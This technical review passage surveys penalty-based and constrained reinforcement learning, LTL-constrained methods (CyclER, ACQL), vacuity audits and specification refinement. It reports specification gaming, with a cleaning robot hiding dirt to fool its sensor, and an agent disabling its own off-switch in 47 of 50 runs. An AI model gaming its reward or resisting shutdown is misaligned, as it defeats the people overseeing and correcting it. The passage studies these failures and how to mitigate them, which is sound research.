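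For a single starting state the argument is short. I take $R_{\min}\le 0\le R_{\max}$ and write $x<0$ for the reward on entering an unsafe state. Let $\pi$ be a safest policy, which fails with probability $f$, and $\pi'$ a less safe one, which fails with probability $f'\ge f+C$. Then

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ D\,R_{\min}+f\,x,\qquad V(\pi')\ \le\ D\,R_{\max}+f'\,x,$$

and subtracting gives

$$V(\pi)-V(\pi')\ \ge\ C\,|x|-D\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}).$$

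The safest policy wins whenever $|x|>D\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/C$. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call the threshold the Minmax penalty and write it as

$$\bar R_{\min}=\min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

In their example, one action leads straight to an unsafe state and the other reaches the goal in two steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, and remaining in a terminal state gives 0. When the moves are deterministic, $D=2$ and $C=1$, so the threshold is −2. This threshold is exact because the safe route gives a total reward of −2, so a learner that loses less than 2 by failing gets more reward by failing.

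The theorem's further claim, that any milder penalty always produces an unsafe policy, is false. Suppose the goal and the danger zone are both one step away, the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The formula yields a penalty of −1, but the learner goes to the goal even without a penalty. So the Minmax penalty is sufficient but not always necessary. It is nearly necessary when the unsafe route earns the maximum reward at nearly every step and the safe route earns the minimum.

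Both $D$ and $C$ depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Suppose a safe route takes ten steps at −1 each, while a shortcut takes five but ends in the danger zone once in 1,000 runs. The shortcut saves 5, so the penalty has to exceed about $5/0.001=5{,}000$ for the safe route to have the higher expected return (the formula gives 10,000). If the shortcut fails once in a million runs, the penalty has to exceed about five million. As with $\zeta$ in the goal-state reduction, no penalty chosen in advance is large enough for every environment.

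### Estimating the penalty while learning

The ROSARL algorithm estimates the penalty from the learner's own values. It records the lowest and highest rewards and value estimates so far, all starting at 0, and sets the penalty to

$$\min(R_{\min},\ V_{\min}-V_{\max}).$$

Whenever the learner enters an unsafe state, it receives the penalty instead of the ordinary reward. The update rule stays the same, but the program must be able to read the learner's value estimates, which some algorithms don't have.

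The formula no longer includes $C$. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that $C$ is 1 in deterministic environments, and that in random environments every accidental failure lowers the value estimates and so raises the penalty. That works if failures are frequent. On the shortcut that fails once in 1,000 runs, accurate value estimates never fall much below −10, so the penalty stays near 10 when it should be 5,000, and the learner keeps taking the shortcut.

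The first of the method's three test environments was a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. Q-learning ran for 10,000 episodes, with results averaged over 70 runs. Of the fixed penalties from 0 to −5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. With more randomness, the learned penalty grew and the robot took longer detours, but failures still became more common because it started right beside the lava.

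The comparison with constrained methods used a harder version of a task from Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark. A simulated robot drives to a goal among obstacles, and any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and each method had ten runs. TRPO with the learned penalty was compared with plain TRPO, and with TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier and CPO, both with a cost limit of 0. These three baselines earned high returns in short episodes that often ended in a crash. TRPO with the learned penalty crashed far less often and still learned to reach the goal, at somewhat lower returns. In the third environment, which had one large obstacle and used five runs, random actions made little difference to the failure rate of TRPO with the learned penalty.

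This is a striking result for a method that only changes a reward, but I don't think it shows that penalties are better than constraints. With a limit of 0, the multiplier update above can only raise $\lambda$, since no policy has a negative cost. The Lagrangian learner therefore also had a growing penalty, and the difference in results may come from how fast it grew. The ranking of the baselines also varies between studies. CPO accumulated less cost than the Lagrangian method here, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this consistent with Ray and colleagues' benchmark. But Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO did poorly compared with Lagrangian methods.

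### A budget that calls for a mixture

Some constrained problems have no correct penalty. Suppose the robot chooses once between two actions. The first has reward 1 and cost 1, the second has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.4. If the robot takes the first action with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $p$, so the best policy has $p=0.4$.

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the learner maximises $p\,(1-\lambda)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the costly action. It always takes that action and exceeds the budget when $\lambda<1$, and gives up all the reward by never taking it when $\lambda>1$. At $\lambda=1$ every $p$ scores 0, so the policy that always exceeds the budget is optimal along with the right one, and the reward does not preserve optimality. Changing the rewards for the two actions does not help, because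 only the difference between them determines which policies are optimal.

Fixing a single penalty may not solve a constrained problem, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas a constrained MDP may not. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example where the only optimal policy is random, with probabilities that depend on where the runs start. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the idea that one could find the optimal multiplier, fix it, and solve the resulting MDP the "scalarization fallacy".

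Lagrangian methods avoid this problem by continually adjusting the penalty $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda$ rises by $0.6\alpha$ each time the robot takes the costly action and falls by $0.4\alpha$ each time it takes the free one. These changes balance if the robot takes the costly action 40% of the time. So $\lambda$ hovers around 1 and the policy keeps switching between the two actions, which makes the average cost right although each policy along the way is wrong. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this behaviour by updating the multipliers while the policy runs.

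Getting one final policy that mixes correctly is harder. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), simulates a problem almost identical to this one. The policy kept swinging between the two extremes when the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, which is the usual choice in the literature according to the post. The policy settled on the right mixture when it changed more slowly than the multiplier.

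A policy can use memory instead of randomness if the choice recurs. Suppose the robot faces it five times and may incur a total cost of at most 2. A reward machine that tracks the accumulated cost can give a reward of 1 for each of the first two costly actions and a large penalty for a third, and the best policy is then deterministic. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) similarly proves that, on a suitably extended MDP, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of exceeding the cost limit below a chosen level. But a cap on the cost of each run differs from a cap on the average cost, and in the one-shot example a per-run cap would rule out the costly action altogether.

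With neural networks, the constrained solution may not even tie for the minimum of the penalised objective at the optimal multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level between 0 and 1. If $\sin x$ is added as a penalty instead, the minimum is at one end of the interval whatever the coefficient, but the constrained solution is always between the ends. Tuning the penalty also takes more training. To make a network use half of its parameters, they needed seven full training runs with different penalties, where a constrained method can do it in one.

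### A rule is not a budget

A single penalty can work for a rule such as "never enter the danger zone", which allows no violations, whereas a budget allows some. If the limit in the example is 0 instead of 0.4, the best policy always takes the free action, and any $\lambda$ above 1 yields it. *ReLOAD* makes the same exception for limits close to the lowest or highest possible value. Kushwaha and colleagues encode a rule that must hold at every step as a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty, which is ROSARL's setting. The mixing example is therefore no objection to ROSARL, which does not claim to handle budgets.

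The remaining objections to penalties are more practical. Ramirez and colleagues worry about accountability, because an outsider can check a stated limit, whereas someone who lowers a penalty coefficient relaxes the rule and can call the change tuning. Ray and colleagues' second objection also still holds, since a learner that relies on penalties to discover which states are dangerous has to enter them first.

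In a small experiment from October 2026, a fixed penalty enforced a rule, with some help. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with four units of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug, and its sensor counts every cell that doesn't look dirty. Osei trained one deep Q-network on the sensor's reward alone and a second with an added penalty of 2 for each unit it covered and for any unit it was still carrying at the end.

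| Final policy | Sensor reading (of 25 cells) | Units delivered (of 4) | Units covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The penalty is well aimed. Each unit that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's hands, so the sensor's gain over an episode equals the number of deliveries plus the cost. Leaving aside discounting and reward shaping, the learner's total is then

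$$\text{deliveries}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{cost},$$

and any $\lambda$ above 1 makes hiding dirt worse than leaving it alone. The identity also means that a hard cap of $K$ on the cost would guarantee at least as many deliveries as the sensor's gain minus $K$, in every episode. Osei did not test such a cap.

The penalty accounts for only part of this result, because half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the number of deliveries then fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty. The result also comes from a single layout.

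Osei writes that the final policy abandons no dirt, but the reported cost of 1 with nothing covered means that the robot ended the episode still holding a unit. Its incentive to deliver that unit was weak because the penalty for holding it comes only at step 40 and the network's input doesn't include the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 or more steps away counts for less than the immediate reward of 1 for picking up the dirt.

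## A task reward combined with a logical constraint

The constrained problems above put a limit on a cost. An engineer may instead state the task as an LTL formula and use an ordinary reward for whatever the formula leaves open, such as how much energy a patrol uses. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints*, look for

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^*}R(\pi),$$

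where $\Pi^*$ is the set of policies with the highest satisfaction probability and $R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted task reward. No amount of task reward can make up for a lower satisfaction probability. Kazemi and colleagues treat the same problem with average rewards, but their method can't handle a danger zone. Shah and colleagues allow any LTL formula and train neural networks.

There may be no best policy. For example, the robot that earns its reward at its workplace but must keep returning to its charger can always gain a little more discounted reward by postponing its first visit to the charger. But if it postpones that visit forever, it violates the formula. The theory avoids this problem by assuming a finite set of policies.

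### One objective for both

Shah and colleagues turn the formula into a number using a scheme from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023). The scheme matches the version of the goal-state reduction that discounts only at rewards, so at $\gamma=0.99$ every satisfying run has a value of 100. $V(\pi)$ denotes a policy's value under this scheme.

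The learner then maximises $R(\pi)+\lambda V(\pi)$ with a fixed weight $\lambda$. Let the task reward per step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let $\epsilon$ be the gap in $V$ between the best policies and all others. An inferior policy can gain at most $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ in task reward, and it loses at least $\lambda\epsilon$ on the formula. The formula therefore takes priority if

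$$\lambda>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

In the patrol example, suppose both outcomes of *gamble* also give a task reward of 1 per step, while the ring gives none. At $\gamma=0.99$, *loop* scores $100\lambda$ and *gamble* scores $100+50\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 2 for *loop* to score higher, as the formula requires. If the gamble failed only once in 1,000 runs, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1,000. The formula's part of the score would then be about 100,000, and a 0.1% error in estimating it would be about as large as the entire task reward of 100.

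A fixed weight can work here, unlike in the example with a cost budget of 0.4, because the constraint requires the highest possible $V$ rather than a value in between. But the gap $\epsilon$ depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so Shah and colleagues tune $\lambda$, raising it until the results on the formula hardly change.

### Why the learner ignores the formula

With a large enough weight, the right policy scores highest, but a deep reinforcement learning algorithm may never find it. In FlatWorld, one of Shah and colleagues' test environments, a dot moving around a plane must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region and never enter a blue one. Scattered purple regions give a small task reward.

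Until some run has visited all three coloured regions, the formula contributes no reward, whatever the value of $\lambda$, while the purple regions give reward from the first visit. As the learner gets better at collecting purple rewards, its runs concentrate around those regions, and it becomes even less likely to complete a round by chance. In one training run, the dot moved to a corner and stayed there.

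### Paying for part of a round

Shah and colleagues' remedy is Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), which replaces the reward at accepting states with partial credit. It uses the fact that a run satisfying the constraint must keep going around cycles of the automaton with an accepting state.

1. Before training, a depth-first search lists the minimal accepting cycles. Each starts and ends at the same accepting state and passes through no other state twice. The journal version of 2025 also lists the minimal paths from the starting state to a first accepting state.
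2. During a run, the program records which automaton transitions the run has taken since it last accepted.
3. When the run accepts or ends, the program looks back over the stretch since the last acceptance. For each cycle $c$ with $|c|$ transitions, it computes a reward of $1/|c|$ for the first time the run took each of them.
4. The learner receives the rewards for whichever cycle gives the highest total over that stretch.

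Suppose a robot must repeatedly visit a workshop, a store and a charger in that order, and the cycle has one transition for each place. A robot that gets as far as the store earns a reward of 2/3, compared with 0 without shaping.

The program chooses the cycle afterwards because some cycles may be impossible in the environment. For example, FlatWorld's automaton has a shortcut for a dot that is in the yellow and green regions at once, but these regions don't overlap. Nobody has to encode this in the program, since no run will earn credit for the shortcut.

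The record in step 2 stops a learner from collecting credit forever by repeating a loop in the automaton that never reaches the accepting state. Without the record, such a loop could earn credit each time round if it shares a transition with an accepting cycle.

### When the guarantee is exact

A completed round earns exactly 1 in total, even with detours, because removing the detours leaves a minimal cycle, and the run has taken every transition in it. Satisfying runs therefore have the same value as before. A failing run can gain credit only for its last, unfinished round, and that credit is less than it would get for one more acceptance. In the example with three rooms, a policy that always stops at the store is worth 2/3. A policy that satisfies the formula with probability $p$ is worth at least $100p$, so it ranks higher whenever $p$ is at least 0.7%.

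If failing runs accept at most $M$ times on average under every policy, Shah and colleagues' proof gives

$$0\le(1-\gamma)V_{\text{cyc}}(\pi)-\Pr(\pi\text{ satisfies the formula})\le 1-\gamma^{M+1},$$

where $V_{\text{cyc}}$ is the value with partial credit. For $M=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the policy with the highest $V_{\text{cyc}}$ falls at most 0.105 short of the best satisfaction probability.

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the ranking of policies is exact. All such policies tie at $1/(1-\gamma)$, every other policy has a lower value, and the task reward ranks the tied policies. If the best achievable probability is below 1, two equally reliable policies may differ in the partial credit they receive on failing runs. The large weight $\lambda$ also multiplies this difference, which can then outweigh the task reward that was meant to break the tie.

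The assumptions suit finite problems with policies that never randomise. Suppose a robot at its charger leaves for a dead end with probability $q$ at each step. It accepts about $1/q$ times before it fails, so no single $M$ covers every $q$. As $q$ shrinks, the policy's value also approaches the maximum, and the gap $\epsilon$ disappears. PPO trains policies that randomise in just this way. (The 2024 version also assumed that every policy has at least some fixed chance of satisfying the formula, which is false wherever a robot can choose to do nothing. The journal version drops this assumption.)

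The proof doesn't cover a second variant of CyclER, which also rewards the robot for getting closer to its next region. If distances are scaled between 0 and 1, a round between distant rooms can earn almost twice as much as one between neighbouring rooms. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time on long rounds could then rank above one that always succeeds on short rounds.

### Results with CyclER

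The 2024 experiments used FlatWorld and two other environments. In one, a 10-by-10 grid, the agent had to keep visiting three kinds of tile and lost reward in penalty areas. In the other, Safety-Gym, a simulated robot had to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and earned task reward in bonus areas. The baseline was LCER, Voloshin and colleagues' method. Both LCER and CyclER used counterfactual experience. The table shows the average number of accepting visits per run and the average task reward.

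| Method | Grid: visits | Grid: reward | FlatWorld: visits | FlatWorld: reward | Safety-Gym: visits | Safety-Gym: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER with distances | – | – | 0.56 | 6.1 | 0.42 | 23.4 |
| CyclER | 1.08 | −9.8 | 0.27 | 5.4 | 0 | 9.8 |
| LCER | 0.04 | −4.1 | 0 | 17.1 | 0 | 100.3 |
| LCER, formula only | 0.11 | −21.3 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 0 | 7.4 |

LCER collected the most task reward but almost never completed a round. The formula's weight in Safety-Gym, $\lambda=300$, was high enough to favor completing rounds. Without discounting, CyclER with distances scores $0.42\cdot300+23.4\approx149$ and LCER scores 100, so LCER learned a worse policy by its own objective. Distraction by the task reward is only part of the explanation, since LCER did little better when the formula was its only source of reward (last row).

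In two of the three environments, even the best method averaged less than one completed round per run, although the formula requires infinitely many. Shah and colleagues don't report the probability of satisfying the formula. In FlatWorld, this probability would be zero for every trained policy if its random movements continued forever, because the dot would eventually enter the blue region.

The journal version keeps FlatWorld, adds a task with four coloured zones, and compares CyclER with TLTL and BHNR, the two robustness scores from the HPRS experiments. CyclER with distances did much better than both. Each method had its own weight (on the button task, 100 for CyclER, 10 for TLTL and 1 for BHNR), so differences in task reward partly reflect different trade-offs. In a simpler FlatWorld task with two regions to visit and no task reward, LCER also learned reliably, but CyclER learned faster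 and accepted more often.

### Does CyclER work with any learner?

CyclER changes only the states and rewards, so by the usual definition it is algorithm-independent. But many algorithms aren't designed for the rewards it produces. These rewards arrive only when a round or a run ends, so a learner that updates after every step has to wait. They also depend on the record of past transitions and on what the robot does later in the round, neither of which the learner observes. The same action in the same product state can therefore earn 1/3 on one occasion and nothing on another, which violates an assumption of Q-learning's convergence proof. The combined objective is a further complication because it discounts the task reward at every step but the formula's reward only at acceptances.

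These features matter less to PPO, which learns from whole runs. Shah and colleagues used PPO for all the journal experiments. In 2024 they used it for everything except the grid, where they used double deep Q-networks. The grid result shows that a value-based learner can benefit, at least on a small problem.

*RECREG* (October 2026), a shielding study, gives some reason for caution. It tested a cycle-based form of shaping, which may differ from CyclER's, with two learners on a grid world. With shaping, one learner trained more stably and reached the optimal policy, but the other collapsed to a policy that was as safe as possible and earned no reward.

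### Building the automaton into the learner

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents ACQL, a method that splits the automaton's transitions into those that make the task fail and those that advance it. The learner has to handle the two kinds separately, so ACQL does not work with every reinforcement learning algorithm.

For each automaton state $q$, the program finds the transitions into states from which acceptance is impossible. The safety condition for $q$ is that the robot must avoid the labels that trigger these transitions. The remaining transitions give the goals for $q$. For example, the task might be to reach $g_1$ or $g_2$ without entering an unsafe region, and then to reach $g_3$. In the first stage, the goals are $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the robot must stay out of the unsafe region. In the second stage, the only goal is $g_3$, and the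 safety condition no longer applies.

The learner observes the current goals along with the state, so it can use hindsight experience replay, an existing technique for learning from failed attempts. If a run was meant to reach $g_1$ but ended somewhere else, the program stores it again as a successful attempt to reach that other place. This gives the learner useful rewards long before it completes the task, as long as the goals are positions that the program can swap in this way.

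Safety has its own value function. Let $c$ be the margin by which the robot currently meets the safety condition, negative if it violates it. $Q^c(s,a)$ estimates the expected value of the smallest margin from now on. The policy picks the action with the highest reward value among those with $Q^c(s,a)>0$, or the safest action if there are none. To learn $Q^c$, the program moves it towards

$$\gamma_c\min\{c,\;Q^c(s',\pi(s'))\}+(1-\gamma_c)\,c,$$

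and raises $\gamma_c$ towards 1 during training.

Manganaris and colleagues prove convergence to an optimal policy for finite problems in which every state has an action that counts as safe. The safety values must change fastest, the reward values more slowly and $\gamma_c$ slowest. They also state that the final policy never violates the safety condition if some policy can avoid doing so. This holds in deterministic environments, but in random ones a policy can have a safe expected margin and still sometimes violate the condition, as happened with the new dock that jammed 40% of the time.

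The experiments also capped $\gamma_c$ at 0.98. If the margin is 1 until a violation $k$ steps ahead and −1 from then on, the learned value is $1-2\cdot0.98^k$. This is positive for $k\ge35$, so an unavoidable violation 35 or more steps away looks safe. This does little harm if the robot can still turn back later, but it could matter for a vehicle with a long braking distance.

### Results with ACQL

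Manganaris and colleagues trained three simulated robots (a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant") on five tasks. The baselines were the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which learns a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step, and a reward machine with counterfactual experience and shaping. Each method had five training runs of 5 million steps, except that LOF had 5 million steps for each goal. The table shows the ant's success rate, followed by its reward, which is roughly how many of 1,000 steps it spent near the final goal.

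| Task for the ant | ACQL | LOF | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 98.8%, 556 | 91.2%, 53 | 1.2%, 6 |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8%, 587 | 76.2%, 158 | 2.5%, 5 |
| One goal, avoiding a region | 85.0%, 684 | 8.8%, 38 | 3.8%, 0 |
| Two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 87.5%, 193 | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 |
| Two goals in an endless loop, avoiding a region | 77.5%, 0.9 | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 |

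ACQL's advantage is largest on the tasks with a safety condition. LOF was competitive on the first two tasks, and with the point mass it had higher success rates than ACQL, 98.8% against 83.8% on the first and 100% against 98.8% on the second. ACQL was also less consistent than it appears from the table. On the fourth task, its success rate with the point mass was 60% with a standard deviation of 54.8, which is possible only if three training runs always succeeded and two never did.

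Without hindsight replay, the average success rate over all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. Success on the tasks with a safety condition fell from 75.4% to 4.6% when the learner instead had to keep a discounted sum of safety costs under a limit, as in an ordinary constrained MDP, even with the best of four limits. A policy for a robot arm that had to reach three goals in order while avoiding a cabinet succeeded in all 16 simulated tests and then ran on the real arm.

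ACQL can't replace CyclER for the problem at the start of this section, because ACQL's reward comes from the automaton and there is no separate task reward to maximise. ACQL also needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, which rules out persistence formulas such as $\mathsf{FG}\,a$, whereas CyclER works with limit-deterministic automata.

Manganaris and colleagues cite CyclER but did not test it. The two sets of experiments are most similar on one formula, which requires an agent to alternate between two regions forever and avoid a third. Shah and colleagues measured the reward a dot in FlatWorld earned for visiting accepting states. Manganaris and colleagues measured the share of 1,000-step runs in which a simulated robot completed at least one loop without a violation. Because the agents and measures differ, we can't tell from these results which method learns the formula better.

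## Specifications that are too coarse or have no effect

Every guarantee so far is about how well a policy satisfies a formula, and assumes that the formula and its labels express what the engineer wants. But a policy can satisfy a formula with probability 1 even if the situation covered by one of the formula's clauses never arises.

### Two routes across a frozen lake

A run satisfies a clause vacuously if the clause holds only because the situation it covers never arises. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is true of any run without requests. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a study from September, demonstrates the problem on a deterministic version of FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula is

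$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{hole}\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}(\mathit{act}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{reset}).$$

The last clause requires an agent that enters the *act* cell to visit the *reset* cell later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through *act* and then *reset*, and the other avoids *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, but only the first shows that the agent can carry out a reset.

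To tell them apart, Bacchiani replaces *reset* with "false", which turns the last clause into $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{act}$. A run that satisfies even this stricter formula $\varphi'$ did not need *reset*. The vacuity score of a policy is the share of its successful runs for which this is true:

$$V(\pi)=\Pr(\text{the run satisfies }\varphi'\mid\text{the run satisfies }\varphi).$$

The route through *act* scores 0 and the other scores 1. For a policy that never succeeds, the score is undefined.

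The environment may cause a high score, so Bacchiani also computes the environmental floor, which is the lowest score of any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability. On this lake the floor is 0, so the environment does not force any policy to avoid *act*. Another statistic, the matched excess, is a policy's score minus the average score of other learned policies with nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward.

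Bacchiani trained Q-learning 50 times with each of three rewards: the task reward alone, a reward for satisfying the formula at the end of the episode, and the same formula reward with potential-based shaping. The mean excess was −0.073, +0.237 and −0.165 respectively. Each policy scores either 0 or 1 on a deterministic grid, so one can recover the counts from these averages. The agent avoided *act* in 28 of the 49 satisfying policies trained on the task reward, 44 of 50 trained on the plain formula reward, and 24 of 50 trained with shaping.

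The plain and shaped formula rewards have the same optimal policies, so the difference between 44 and 24 comes from which of several equally good policies Q-learning happened to find. No theorem about optimality preservation establishes which of these policies an algorithm will learn.

Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the policy that triggers the clause, and to add tests that force its condition to occur. Adding tests seems safer. If the clause is "when there is a fire, sound the alarm", a robot that starts fires has a lower vacuity score than one that doesn't, so engineers who follow the first recommendation would prefer it.

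### Six categories

The audit covers standard small environments and published test problems, and sorts the results into six categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use a clause differently, and the training reward predicts which | The frozen lake |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role whatever the reward | Every learned taxi policy avoided the maintenance warning, so the required return visit never came up |
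| Attenuation | Policies use the clause differently, but the reward doesn't predict how | An office robot may fetch coffee or mail first, and each order went unused in about half the policies |
| Trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | With the task reward alone, the agent disabled its own off-switch in 47 of 50 runs, and with either formula reward in none |
| Learnability or stability split | A satisfying policy exists, but only some rewards lead to it reliably | On a grid with colours to visit in order, shaping succeeded in 28 of 28 runs and the other two rewards in 0 of 28 |
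| Ablation hazard | Weakening a clause and retraining is not a valid test | Most clauses in published specifications |

Bacchiani assigns the invariance label when the environmental floor shows that the environment forces the result, but also when all learned policies agree, so the label doesn't always mean that the result was forced. The taxi experiment had only five runs per reward, and agreement among 15 policies doesn't prove that no other policy was possible.

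### The final verdict and the training

A clause's role in the final runs can differ from its role in training. Suppose *act* lies on the shortest route and *reset* is far away. A learner may avoid *act* because of the clause, and *reset* will then have a vacuity score of 1 even though the clause changed the policy. But if the task reward already leads the robot through both cells, *reset* is necessary for the verdict, although the clause may have contributed nothing to training.

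Bacchiani proves that weakening the clause, retraining, and comparing the policies often can't settle whether the clause has an effect. Suppose $\varphi_{\text{strong}}$ implies $\varphi_{\text{weak}}$, and some policy satisfies $\varphi_{\text{strong}}$ with probability 1. That policy also satisfies $\varphi_{\text{weak}}$ with probability 1, so it is optimal for both formula rewards. On the frozen lake, both routes are optimal with or without the reset clause. If the two training runs end on different routes, the difference may only be due to how the learner broke a tie.

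The result would be more informative if the retrained policy violated the clause the engineer removed. The original reward would have ranked that policy below the best, so the clause did rule something out.

Many weakened formulas fail even simpler checks, for example because weakening two different parts produces the same formula. Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications with 4,526 parts that one could weaken, and only 631 passed the syntactic checks.

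As a control, Bacchiani trained one group of agents to visit *act* and another to avoid it, with 50 runs each. Every run learned its assigned objective. The groups differed in which cells they visited by 0.618 on a standard statistical measure, compared with a chance threshold of 0.026. So the measurement works when the two objectives exclude each other. But agents with opposite instructions could hardly have behaved alike, so the result is weak evidence that it works for subtler clauses. The audit also relies on exact calculations in small, fully known environments. Neural networks in continuous environments would require sampled estimates instead.

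### When a correct formula gives too little guidance

On the grid with ordered colours, the formula was correct and satisfiable, but Q-learning found no satisfying policy even after two million episodes with the plain formula reward. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) deals with such failures by changing the specification. Its program, AutoSpec, represents a task written in the SPECTRL language as a graph. Each node is a region of the environment, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next without leaving a safe area.

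A base algorithm trains a separate policy for every edge. AutoSpec then measures how often each policy succeeds. If the rate is below a threshold $p$, it collects sample runs and tries up to four changes in order:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that runs have reached, using the convex hull of those points. It also removes from the safe area the convex hull of the last few states before each violation.
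2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, which splits the subtask in two.
3. It cuts the starting region with a plane that separates successful starts from failed ones, and keeps the successful side.
4. It adds a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target.

After each change, it trains a new policy for the edge and keeps the first change that reaches the threshold.

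Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. For instance, a smaller target lies inside the original one, and a detour must stay within the original safe area. A policy is therefore at least as likely to satisfy the original specification as the refined one.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the new task is possible. A specification that no run can satisfy is a refinement of every specification, and AutoSpec could produce one if the convex hull of the dangerous states covered the only corridor. AutoSpec protects against this with trial training after each change. It may also miss a useful refinement that exists. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no method can always avoid such misses, because the general problem is undecidable.

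They tested the changes one at a time in an environment with nine rooms:

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Smaller target | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Smaller safe area | 30% | 75% |
| The route is long | Waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points can't reach the goal | Smaller starting region | 40% | 80% |

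The last improvement comes partly from excluding the difficult starting points, which means the policy for the previous stage must now bring the robot to a smaller region. The threshold in these experiments was 0.99, and none of the four results reaches it. The published algorithm would have rejected all four changes, so the experiments must have used a looser rule.

How much AutoSpec helps depends on the base algorithm. In an environment with 100 rooms, success on the whole task rose from almost 0 to about 60% when Ambadkar and colleagues combined AutoSpec with DiRL, which concentrates on one edge at a time. With LSTS, which spreads its training over all edges at once, the agent never reached three of the later regions, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from and could not refine anything.

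On five randomly generated layouts, DiRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. With AutoSpec, it succeeded about 60% of the time according to the main text and about 50% according to the appendix, and computing time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. These overall success rates are products of the rates on single edges, so they are accurate only if each policy ends in the same kinds of states from which Ambadkar and colleagues tested the next one.

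### One wrong label in the patrol example

AutoSpec looks for subtasks that fail, so it won't detect a wrong label that makes a failed run count as a success. In the patrol example, half of the gambles end in a cell with no charger and no exit. If this cell contained a broken charger and the robot's camera labeled it *charge*, those failed runs could count as successes.

According to the labels, *gamble* now produces an accepting transition at every step, whatever the outcome. Its satisfaction probability is 1, the same as for *loop*. With the goal-state reduction at $\zeta=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, *gamble* has a value of 0.999 and *loop* 0.990, so the learner chooses *gamble* and half the time ends up with a flat battery. A higher discount factor won't reverse the order, because *gamble* produces accepting transitions more often. The theorem still holds, because *gamble* is an optimal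 policy for the formula under the labels the learner received.

Random errors can be just as harmful, even when they are very rare. If the camera falsely detects a charger once in a million steps, a robot parked in an empty corridor will get infinitely many *charge* labels with probability 1, and so satisfy $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charge}$. If the camera falsely reports danger at the same rate, every policy eventually violates the safety clause with probability 1, so all policies have satisfaction probability 0 and are all optimal. Missed chargers are much less serious, because a camera that overlooks nine visits out of ten still registers infinitely many on the reliable route.

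### Measured effects of noisy labels

Most research assumes correct labels, as *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for learning many LTL tasks at once, acknowledges about itself. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, published in October, give an example of how unreliable a good sensor can be. In an office with 108 cells, two have coffee machines. The sensor detects coffee in 99% of the cases where it is present, and correctly reports nothing in 99% of the others. When it does report coffee, the probability that the report is true is

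$$\frac{0.99\cdot 2}{0.99\cdot 2+0.01\cdot 106}\approx 0.65.$$

Parac and colleagues tested agents at 100%, 90% and 80% "sensor confidence", which is this second kind of probability. On the map above, 80% confidence requires a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time, so the noise in their experiments is milder than it sounds.

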